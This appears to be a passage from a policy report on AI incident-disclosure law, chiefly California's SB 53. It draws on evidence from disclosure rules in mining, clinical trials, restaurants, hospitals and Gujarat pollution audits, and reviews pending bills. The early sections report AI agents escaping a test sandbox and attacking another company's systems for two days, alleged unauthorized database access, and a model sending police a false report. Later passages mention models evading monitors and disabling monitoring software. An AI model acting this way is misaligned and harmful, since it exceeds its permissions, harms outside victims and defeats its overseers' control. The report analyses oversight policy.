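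Other incidents show what OpenAI's definition would cover. In November, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of several autonomous acts by AI agents. One of OpenAI's agents allegedly gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database, which would almost certainly be reportable. OpenAI's agents also allegedly tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, which would be reportable if the attempt could have exposed anything confidential. An Anthropic model allegedly sent the Philadelphia police a false report. OpenAI's definition would leave this out because it bypassed no security and revealed nothing confidential, although a false tip could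 get someone hurt.

A wider definition also has a drawback. The advocacy groups say companies were reportedly investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. If developers had to report each one within days, a small state office might overlook an important one. A law could require immediate reports of any escape that reaches an outside system, and a periodic count of other events.

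#### Europe

OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach seems to apply to the attack. But the AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. The agents were under test, and OpenAI writes that an internal-only research model was the main driver of the attack. Constantin notes that Europe's reporting rules may therefore not cover that model.

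There are also arguments against applying the Act's exclusion. It doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI never intended a real-world test, but its agents spent more than two days inside another company's live systems, and it would be odd if a developer had more protection after a sandbox failure than in a planned trial. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the same tests, and had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If that preview put the model on the European market, the exclusion might cover one of the models involved but not another.

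By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argued that the law's research exemption covered such testing. The Commission apparently isn't convinced, because on December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that it planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. How it interprets the exemption will affect far more than this attack, because if the exemption covers everything a company does with an unreleased model, European officials could be unable to see how the company uses the model when it has the fewest safeguards.

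### How common such gaps are

Hundreds of agents attacked another company for more than two days without their developer's knowledge, and the state concluded that its law on AI incidents didn't require a report. This one case is enough to show a gap in the law's definition, and legislators can decide whether they intended it without waiting for more examples.

The case doesn't show how many other serious incidents go unreported because of the same gap. It became public because the agents attacked a company that noticed, had the skill to investigate, and complained. If agents had quietly copied data from a less careful victim, or never left their developer's network, the incident might never have become public. The case also doesn't show whether the ratio of 27 to 80 holds for other developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, which could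 mean that they had known and kept quiet, or that the news prompted them to search their own records.

California's first annual report won't settle this either, because it can omit any event that the state places below the threshold, however serious. To find out, the state would have to ask every large developer the question that Bonta's office asked OpenAI, without waiting for another attack to investigate.

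## Evidence from disclosure laws in other industries

Disclosure rules for mines, hospitals, restaurants and factories are older than California's AI law and cover thousands of sites, so researchers have measured some of their effects. These range from fewer injured miners to worse outcomes for the sickest heart patients.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

The closest match to a transparency mandate for AI developers is a US law on mine safety, because much of what it required companies to publish was already public. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Later that year Congress added mine safety disclosures to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. Mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, most of which sell shares to the public, must report serious violations, proposed fines and deaths in their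 quarterly and annual financial reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger at a mine, the owner must also file a separate notice within four business days.

The federal mine-safety agency had put the same records on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, could therefore study a law that only made public information harder to overlook. Using data from 2002 to 2013, they compared two groups of mines, about 2,700 whose owners had to file and about 23,500 whose owners didn't. They measured how much each group changed after the law took effect and treated the difference between the two changes as the law's effect.

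Citations for safety violations per hour of inspection fell 11% at the covered mines relative to the others. Injuries that killed or permanently disabled a miner, or kept one off work for at least a week, fell 13%. The covered mines averaged 1.45 such injuries for every 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 people. A company with 1,000 miners could therefore expect about two fewer of these injuries a year.

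The improvement came with a 7.1% fall in coal mined per hour of work at the covered mines relative to the others. Christensen and colleagues estimate that this decline raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

#### Why repeating public information mattered

The average covered company owned about 24 mines, but the agency's website listed each one separately, often under a subsidiary's name, so working out a company's overall record took effort. Few people visited the site. Financial reports, which investors, analysts and journalists already read, combine all of a company's mines in one place. Senior managers also have to certify these reports, so they can't easily claim to know nothing about the safety record, and some may have been ashamed of it.

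Pressure from investors on managers is a plausible explanation for the fall in injuries. Before the law, share prices barely moved when the agency posted an imminent-danger order online. Once the company also had to file a notice, its shares fell by an average of 0.7% over five trading days. A company's first notice had a larger effect than later ones, and mutual funds reduced their holdings after such notices, especially funds that promise socially responsible investing. But there were only 206 notices, three-quarters of the companies never filed one, and several of these differences are only weakly significant. The evidence for investor pressure is therefore weaker than the evidence that injuries fell.

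The explosion itself might also have made mines safer. According to *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, accident rates fall by 18% to 80% at other mines in the same state in the second year after a disaster, and productivity falls by 11%. If both groups of mines reacted equally to Upper Big Branch, comparing them removes this effect. Christensen and colleagues checked this assumption against 2006, when accidents in West Virginia killed 14 miners and Congress passed a safety law covering every mine, and found that the two groups had reacted alike. They also found that minor citations, which companies don't have to disclose, fell along with serious ones, so inspectors weren't just relabelling serious violations as minor to spare the companies embarrassment.

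The mining result is good evidence that a mandate can change behaviour without revealing anything new. An AI law whose required disclosures mostly repeat system cards could still be worth having if it put the information in front of people who had been ignoring it. The comparison is limited, though, because the mining records came from government inspectors, who visit every underground mine at least four times a year, while AI developers write their own system cards.

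### Clinical trials

A trial of a heart drug might measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other things. If the researchers choose which result to feature after they have seen the data, one of them will probably look good by chance. Registration is meant to prevent this by having researchers name their main outcome in a public database before they publish, so that anyone can check the paper against the entry.

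*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none was registered in advance, and 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. The 25 published from 2000 onwards were all registered in advance, and only two (8%) reported a significant benefit.

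Kaplan and Irvin had no comparison group of unregistered trials after 2000, so something else that changed around then could explain the drop. They found that about the same share of trials used a placebo comparison in both periods, which makes it unlikely that the drop came from testing later treatments against other effective ones. A shortage of effective new heart drugs is harder to rule out. The best evidence that registration contributed to the drop is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Nearly half of the later trials could therefore have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards.

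A safety framework can serve a similar purpose if it specifies a developer's tests and danger thresholds before the model exists. It is less reliable, because the developer can revise it before the results come out.

#### A legal deadline that most sponsors missed

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the national registry, within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. The rule that settled which trials the law covered did not take effect until 2017. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked every trial they could identify as due to report by September 2019. Of these 4,209 trials, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The share reporting on time had not improved since July 2018.

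The regulator could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day, and the median trial reported 59 days late, so the fine for a typical delay could have exceeded $590,000. But DeVito and colleagues found no sign that regulators had taken action against anyone. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31% reported on time.

An earlier study, *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that 13% of trials had reported results within a year and 38% by September 2013. The clearer rule may therefore have helped, although DeVito and colleagues note that the earlier study included some trials the law didn't cover.

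Some details are more encouraging for AI. Companies were more likely to report on time than universities and other non-industry sponsors, and sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few. Frontier developers are large companies with legal departments, so most will probably file their reports on time. But the study didn't assess the quality of what sponsors posted, so it doesn't show whether the developers' reports would be any good.

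### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurant hygiene, posted where customers could see them. Five years later the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that restaurants had become cleaner, that customers had begun to choose cleaner ones, and that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. The study became the standard example of successful disclosure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grades.

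The fall in hospital admissions probably had another cause. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before Los Angeles adopted grades. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling. Applying the original method to other Southern California counties produced the same "effect" of grading, even though none of those counties had changed its grading rules.

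Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a published reply. They found that hospital admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and Northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. The southern comparison is fairer because the outbreak hit the south, though it could hide a real effect if restaurant chains also cleaned up their kitchens in neighbouring counties. Even so, the 20% figure is no longer good evidence that hygiene grades reduce hospital admissions.

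The reanalysis did not cover the other two findings, and there is separate evidence that customers respond to hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* studied what happened when the review site Yelp began to show San Francisco's scores. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones, and by a further 9% when Yelp added a prominent warning. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one.

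But higher inspection scores don't always mean cleaner kitchens. Jin and Leslie's original study found that once grades were public, inspectors became more likely to give scores just above a grade boundary. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious problems with grading, including such large differences between inspectors in New York that the grades there were unreliable.

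### Hospital report cards

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery. Pennsylvania followed in 1992, and both states also published rates for individual surgeons. The rates were adjusted for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see risks that a state database doesn't record, so they could lower their published death rates by turning away the riskiest patients.

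Suppose 1,000 patients need surgery. 600 are fairly healthy and face a 2% risk of death, and 400 are sicker and face a 10% risk, but the database doesn't record the difference. If surgeons operate on everyone, 52 patients die, and the published death rate is 5.2%. Now suppose they turn away 200 of the sicker patients, who face a 15% risk without surgery. Of the 800 who have the operation, 32 die, so the published rate falls to 4%. But 30 of the patients turned away also die, so total deaths rise from 52 to 62.

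Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this by following all elderly Medicare patients who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Relative to other states, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4% to 5% less ill, judged by their hospital use in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a whole did not become less ill, so surgeons seem to have been selecting healthier patients.

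This harmed the sickest patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. More of them also had another heart attack. Deaths in this group rose clearly in only one version of the analysis. Healthier patients had more operations and benefited slightly, while hospital spending rose by about 4%. The harm to sicker patients remained in a comparison of the two states with only their neighbours, but the increase in spending was no longer significant.

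The report cards did have one of the intended benefits: more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. Earlier studies had judged the policy a great success, but they counted only patients who had surgery. When Dranove and colleagues did the same, they also found an apparent fall in deaths. They caution that their data cover at most the first four years and that surgeons might improve later. They also suggest that report cards would work better if they covered everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation.

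### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best-designed of these studies is an experiment on auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Before the experiment, factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements. The rules already barred auditors from working for the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose the right to work.

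Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of these for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
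- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched those of the engineers.

At factories outside the reform, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more pollution at the factories covered by the reform, so incentives seem to have mattered more than the auditors' character.

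Average pollution at these factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, with nearly all of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It seldom took severe action against a factory slightly over the limit, but it often threatened closure or had the electricity cut off when a factory emitted more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of severe penalties.

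The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few control factories had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. The researchers also couldn't test the four parts separately, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Over a longer period, the auditors and the engineers checking them might have learned to collude.

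The auditors reported to the regulator, not the public, so the experiment is relevant to the confidential parts of SB 53. It suggests that confidential reports can change behaviour if they are accurate and the official who reads them can impose a serious penalty. California's emergency office receives summaries that the developers write themselves, and it can't stop a developer from using a model.

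The experiment is also relevant to Illinois's audits, because developers there will choose and pay their own auditors. In Gujarat, auditors who hoped for repeat business had a reason to be lenient despite the formal safeguards.

### What separated success from failure

| Case | Measure | Who could act on it | Enforcement | Check on the facts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety records | Citations under federal rules | Investors and managers | Financial-reporting rules | Government inspections | Fewer citations and injuries |
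| Trial results | Standard tables | Doctors and researchers | Large fines on paper, apparently never used | Review by the registry | 41% on time |
| Restaurant grades | A letter | Customers | Regular inspections | Inspectors of varying strictness | Higher scores, doubtful effect on health |
| Hospital report cards | Adjusted death rates | Patients, insurers and hospitals | Mandatory in two states | State data, but surgeons knew more | Sicker patients did worse |
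| Gujarat audits, reformed | Pollution readings | The regulator | Severe for the worst polluters | Random repeat readings | Less pollution at the dirtiest factories |

The mining and Gujarat cases are the clearest successes. In both, someone other than the company produced the figures, and someone with power over the company read them. Gujarat's unreformed audits had the same measure, regulator and penalties as the reformed ones, but the readings were often false, so the regulator did little with them. This comparison is the strongest in the table because the researchers randomly assigned factories to the reformed or unreformed audits.

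Hospital report cards let interested patients compare death rates easily, which gave surgeons a reason to lower their rates by choosing healthier patients. Companies will also try to manipulate a measure that people use, so it has to cover the cases they would prefer to leave out. The disclosure rules for clinical trials show that a high maximum fine does little if nobody expects to pay it.

These are only five cases, and they differ in many other ways. For example, mining companies might have responded even to a less reliable measure because investors were watching. The cases are therefore better evidence of how a disclosure law can fail than of what makes one succeed.

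### How far this carries over to frontier AI

#### Few companies

The mining study could detect an 11% change because it covered more than 26,000 mines. There are perhaps ten frontier developers, so one company's unusual year could hide an effect of that size. If SB 53 worked as well as the mining law, researchers probably could not tell.

Enforcement is easier in frontier AI because there are few developers. Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 plants, while a Californian official could read every frontier developer's framework in a few weeks. A late report would be obvious, and outsiders have already noticed missing and delayed system cards.

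Random assignment of auditors would be harder for frontier AI. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the factories, and an auditor could measure a factory's pollution in three visits of about a day each. Only a few organizations can evaluate frontier models, and METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to study one question. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to learn a client's business. A public body could still choose and pay the evaluator for several years at a time, although some evaluators would have to give up other work with the developers.

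#### No agreed measure of danger

All mines count injuries the same way, so investors can compare their injury rates. Investors can't compare two AI developers' biological risks because test scores depend on each developer's testing methods. A mandate that puts such scores in financial reports would probably have less effect than the mining law did.

Some other figures are easier to compare, such as how often a model escaped its test environment or how many days a developer took to report an incident after discovering it. A law could require developers to track these. They would be more like mining citations, except that the developer would do the counting. California's dispute with OpenAI over the number of such incidents shows why someone else would have to check the figures.

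Developers might also respond to a published measure as the surgeons did. If a law requires full test results only for models on sale, a company with a worrying result could keep the model for internal use, and the public would see no results. A report on every frontier model that a company trains, released or not, would leave less room for selection than a report on each product. This would be similar to the remedy that Dranove and colleagues propose for hospitals.

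#### Rare catastrophes

Restaurant grading shows how hard it is to measure whether a policy prevents rare events. In a working paper on the same reanalysis, Ho and colleagues report that a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions for food poisoning. As a result, even methods sounder than the original one can't reliably detect a large effect of grading.

AI catastrophes would be rarer still. If one occurred every 20 years on average without a disclosure law, and the law halved that rate, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 61% without the law and 78% with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the law had worked.

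Researchers will have to count smaller events, such as unauthorized access by AI agents, and assume that fewer of them means a lower risk of catastrophe. The mining case shows that this assumption needs testing. Experts had doubted that fewer citations would mean fewer injuries, and Christensen and colleagues could check because mines record thousands of injuries. They did not show that the law prevented explosions like the one that prompted it. There have been no AI catastrophes, so researchers cannot check whether the smaller events track the risk of one.

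#### Fast change

Mine safety inspectors can count the same kinds of injury for decades, but tests of AI capabilities quickly become too easy to be informative. If legislators require a fixed list of tests so that results are comparable, the list will soon be out of date, and if they keep changing it, nobody can follow the trend. Facts about a company's conduct should stay useful for longer, such as whether it ran the tests it had promised and how long outside testers had access to the model.

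The institutions in these studies also moved slowly. The US government took ten years to turn its law on trial results into a working rule, and two years later most sponsors were still missing the deadline. The hospital report cards did harm within four years, while any improvement in surgeons' skills might have taken longer to appear. AI developers release several generations of models in four years, so a disclosure law that took as long to work would come too late for most of the models it was meant to make safer.

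## Whether mandates demand too much or too little

Some critics of SB 53 and similar laws think that compulsory disclosure is expensive, legally doubtful and sometimes dangerous. Others think it is too weak because it leaves developers in charge of their own models' safety. Lawmakers have lately paid more attention to the second group. The main bills pending in December 2026 would let governments block or delay a model as well as require disclosure about it.

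### Objections that mandates ask too much

#### Lawyers may cut candid passages

If a mistake in a system card can lead to a penalty, lawyers will review the card more closely and may remove passages that are honest but risky. Nobody seems to have measured whether this has happened since SB 53 took effect. Developers still publish unflattering findings, as OpenAI did in November when it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes better at evading monitors, but readers can't see what a company cut. METR compared two versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found the public one less informative about the pace of AI research. This is the closest thing to direct evidence, but it doesn't show that lawyers or SB 53 caused the difference.

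Company lawyers probably worry more about securities law than about SB 53's own penalties, since investors can claim far more than SB 53's maximum penalty, and SB 53 has a good-faith exemption. SB 53's redaction rules don't reduce the risk of investor lawsuits, because companies can't redact information just because it is embarrassing. Confidential reports to the state reduce the risk somewhat, since plaintiffs' lawyers can't simply download them.

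#### Published results may help attackers

A detailed report on a model's safeguards could show an attacker where they are weak. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of someone using a system card this way, but an attacker would be unlikely to disclose it. SB 53 addresses most of this concern by requiring only summaries and allowing redactions for cybersecurity and public safety. Confidential reporting protects the details better, but it also gathers several companies' secrets in one government office, which becomes a target for spies.

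A warning can be useful even if it leaves out the dangerous details. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings. Organizations could therefore start replacing vulnerable systems without learning how to break them.

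#### Small companies pay more, relative to their size

Writing for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, Perault argues in *AI Model Facts* that penalties for inaccurate or incomplete disclosures make compliance expensive, because a company has to pay people to make sure there are no errors. A large company already has lawyers and policy staff, but a start-up may not even have a general counsel, and if every state demands something different, it has to take engineers off its product to keep up. Perault argues that this would make the market more concentrated over time.

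A fixed compliance cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take 20% of revenue at a company that earned $10 million, 0.4% at one that earned $500 million, and 0.01% at one that earned $20 billion. But the $2 million is hypothetical, and Perault gives no cost figures.

Most of the objection does not hold for SB 53 because of its revenue threshold. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models have no duties unless their own training takes them over the computing threshold. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have only the lighter duties, and their basic transparency report is close to what Perault would accept, a proposed fact sheet called "AI Model Facts." The sheet would list the model's release date, languages, knowledge cutoff and terms of service, the location of the company's headquarters, and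 perhaps scores on standard benchmarks. Leading developers already publish most of this, so a law that required only the fact sheet would add almost no information about a model's dangers.

Perault expects companies to compete to offer the most helpful transparency, and cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example that others might copy. Some did, but the differences that Wan and colleagues found among 13 companies suggest that such competition does little to make the companies that disclose least disclose more.

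The objection is stronger against the broader requirements Perault lists, such as disclosing training data, energy use and the names of outside contributors. It could also regain some strength against SB 53 if legislators lower the thresholds, as one of the new California bills would.

#### The state may not be allowed to compel some statements

Perault writes that the First Amendment generally lets the government make a company disclose commercial information only if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement is not "unduly burdensome". Perault relies on two decisions in which the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against California laws.

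In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court struck down a requirement for online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. It found the assessments "highly subjective" and the duty onerous. It also held that the First Amendment limits requirements to report even when only the government receives the reports, so keeping them confidential would not fully resolve the constitutional problem. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a law requiring social media companies to post their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderated content. The court thought this made companies "express a view" on politically charged subjects.

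Like SB 53, the second law asked companies to describe their own policies, so letting each developer write its own safety framework may not be enough to protect SB 53 from a challenge. But neither decision settles the question for frontier AI. Both cases were about how companies handle other people's speech, and a court might see a description of how a company protects its model weights as an ordinary fact about a product.

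SB 53's requirements to report facts, such as that a model disabled its monitoring software, look less exposed to legal challenge than its requirements to report judgments, such as that the remaining catastrophic risk is low. Experts disagree about how to make such judgments. If courts agree with Perault, legislators could require test conditions, scores and incident counts instead of overall assessments. Researchers such as Reed and colleagues already want more of that information, though a long list of required figures might prompt the objection that the mandate is too burdensome.

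#### Reports due at release come at a bad time

A report that a company must publish before a release can delay the release. Companies are usually in a hurry at that point, so safety staff will be under pressure to finish the report quickly, even if its quality suffers. Nobody has compared rushed reports with unhurried ones, but outside testers already complain that developers often give them only days to test a model before launch.

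A company may have been using a model internally for months before releasing it, and somebody could already have stolen it by then. A rule tied to release can also lead people to think that an unreleased model is safe. If the rule is burdensome enough, a company might keep its best model for its own use.

One alternative is to require companies to publish a report every quarter, even if they haven't released anything. The report could cover unreleased models that are much more capable than the public ones, and companies could delay publishing sensitive details by a few months. SB 53's summaries of internal deployment are similar, but the public doesn't see them.

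Periodic reports can quickly become outdated. If a company files a quarterly report on March 31 and starts using a new model on April 1, officials have to judge the new model from evidence about the old one for three months. This is acceptable if models improve gradually and the safeguards have some margin, for example if they would still be adequate for any model the company expects to train within six months. It works less well as progress speeds up. If models improve twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a company would have to report about every six weeks to keep officials as current as quarterly reports used to.

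The theoretical worry that mandatory disclosure discourages testing also supports this side of the argument. Requiring periodic reports doesn't address that worry, but requiring developers to test would.

### Objections that disclosure is too weak

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani et al.), which the governor commissioned before SB 53, warned that "transparency alone is insufficient". It cited the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding of smoking even though evidence was available, and concluded that companies' claims need independent validation. The comparison fits AI imperfectly because SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can still mislead people by choosing which true statements to publish.

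California's legislators followed this advice and put audits in SB 53, but later removed them. A California State Assembly analysis explains that the audits would have started late to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step that would be inadequate as a federal law. Besides the lack of verification, ARI has three main criticisms of the law.

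The law sets no minimum standard. ARI argues that a company could comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they matter. No leading developer has published anything so blunt, and doing so would invite criticism. The vague frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored are a more realistic example of the problem. ARI also points out that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on sale, though the company would have to act if its own framework promised to.

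SB 53 may also go out of date, because only the legislature can change its main definitions. ARI thinks this matters less in California, which passes hundreds of bills a year, than in Congress, which can take years to amend a law even when everyone agrees on the change. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency decide which companies the law covers and which incidents they must report. ARI's view of California has held up so far, since a bill to rewrite SB 53 appeared less than a year after the law took effect.

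Finally, SB 53 gives nobody emergency powers. ARI wants federal experts to be able to act if they learn of an imminent catastrophe. The federal government has since used export controls to force a model off the market, but it did so without published criteria.

Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, seems to agree with some of this. ARI quotes him as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

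Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the law, SB 53, against ten principles on a four-level scale. SB 53 gets "partial" for three (security, transparency and cooperation), "vague" for five, including safety and accountability, and "absent" for data stewardship and explainability. It doesn't get the top rating for any principle, mainly because it doesn't require independent audits, create a dedicated regulator or ban deploying a dangerous model.

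These ratings assess the text of the law, not how companies have responded to it. Some also reflect the law's narrow purpose. SB 53 was never meant to regulate training data, for instance. Stanford Law School acknowledges that the vetoed SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles and that California's political process rejected those provisions. The school's complaint that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions" is overstated, because large developers must also disclose test results and incidents.

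Dissatisfaction spread after the summer's incidents. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition claimed that the public and lawmakers have no "meaningful insight" into what the models can do. This is an exaggeration, since METR, OpenAI and Hugging Face had already published a good deal about the July attack, but the companies had controlled most of what came out.

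Replacing disclosure with standards and audits has a practical problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. Some of the requirements also can't begin until others are finished. For example, an auditor can't check a model against a standard for biological risk until somebody has written one that measures the right thing.

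### Who has acted on disclosures

The reply to these objections is that disclosure gives other people information they can act on. Legislators can see what to regulate, prosecutors can find false statements, insurers can price risks, customers can choose safer products, and staff can hold their employer to its commitments. These uses would justify a modest law if they happened in practice.

Legislators responded to the Hugging Face attack. Within two days of OpenAI announcing its role, House members had unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was trying to add rules on containing models to a larger bill because of the attack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Prosecutors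 acted too. California issued a subpoena in September and filed a lawsuit in November.

Employees of leading AI companies have also pushed for new rules. In July, more than 1,300 of them signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI research. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have federal experts track how far AI systems can develop their successors, and the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it as a direct response to the statement. But these employees knew about the risk from their work and didn't need a transparency report to learn of it.

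There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of an insurer changing a premium, or a large customer switching suppliers, because of something in a safety disclosure. Such decisions are usually private, so some may have happened unnoticed.

These cases are better evidence for disclosure than for a mandate. OpenAI's announcement wasn't a report under SB 53, and lawmakers reacted to a dramatic attack that the victim had already detected. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan complains in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports.

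SB 53 has been useful as a first step because it gave California definitions, a reporting office and a list of covered companies' duties, which legislators can now amend. After the attack, they could also see where the incident definition failed. The law could still do harm if Congress copied it and barred states from going further, and ARI's critique is mainly about that possibility.

### What the pending bills would add

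As of early December 2026, none of these bills is law. The table compares their main provisions with SB 53.

| Law or bill | Disclosure | Audit | Government testing | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Frameworks, release reports, confidential reports on incidents and internal use | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frameworks, release reports and incident reports (July version) | By independent verifiers | No, it relies on the verifiers | Yes |
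| MONITOR Act | At least what the regulator needs for approval | By independent verifiers | No, it relies on the verifiers | Yes, no release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Frameworks, incident reports | By government evaluators inside the company | Yes, before internal use or release | Yes, with emergency orders |
| California AB 1 | More kinds of incident, within 24 hours | By evaluators the state assigns | Through those evaluators | Yes, by emergency order |
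| California SB 27 | Monthly reports on the use of computing power | Independent checks of those reports | Not among its main provisions | Can limit research computing and delay internal use |

#### In Congress

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced its rules on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Federal officials would license the organizations that verify developers' claims. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model, including one used internally.

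The July bill was also meant to address the objection about small companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes a supporter who says that tying coverage to substantial research spending would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". But the bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting, as the essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this restriction on states and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers.

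Trahan has since put forward a revised version, without Obernolte's formal support, that would not override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of three serious bills now before Congress, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system of evaluations and could block a dangerous model, but a developer wouldn't have to meet a fixed standard first.

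The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors inside all AI companies, not just those that volunteer. Most emergency powers require officials to find a reason to stop a model, but under MONITOR's licensing requirement, an unfinished evaluation would be enough to hold up a release. That makes the bill safer if the tests are good, but more burdensome if they are slow or uninformative.

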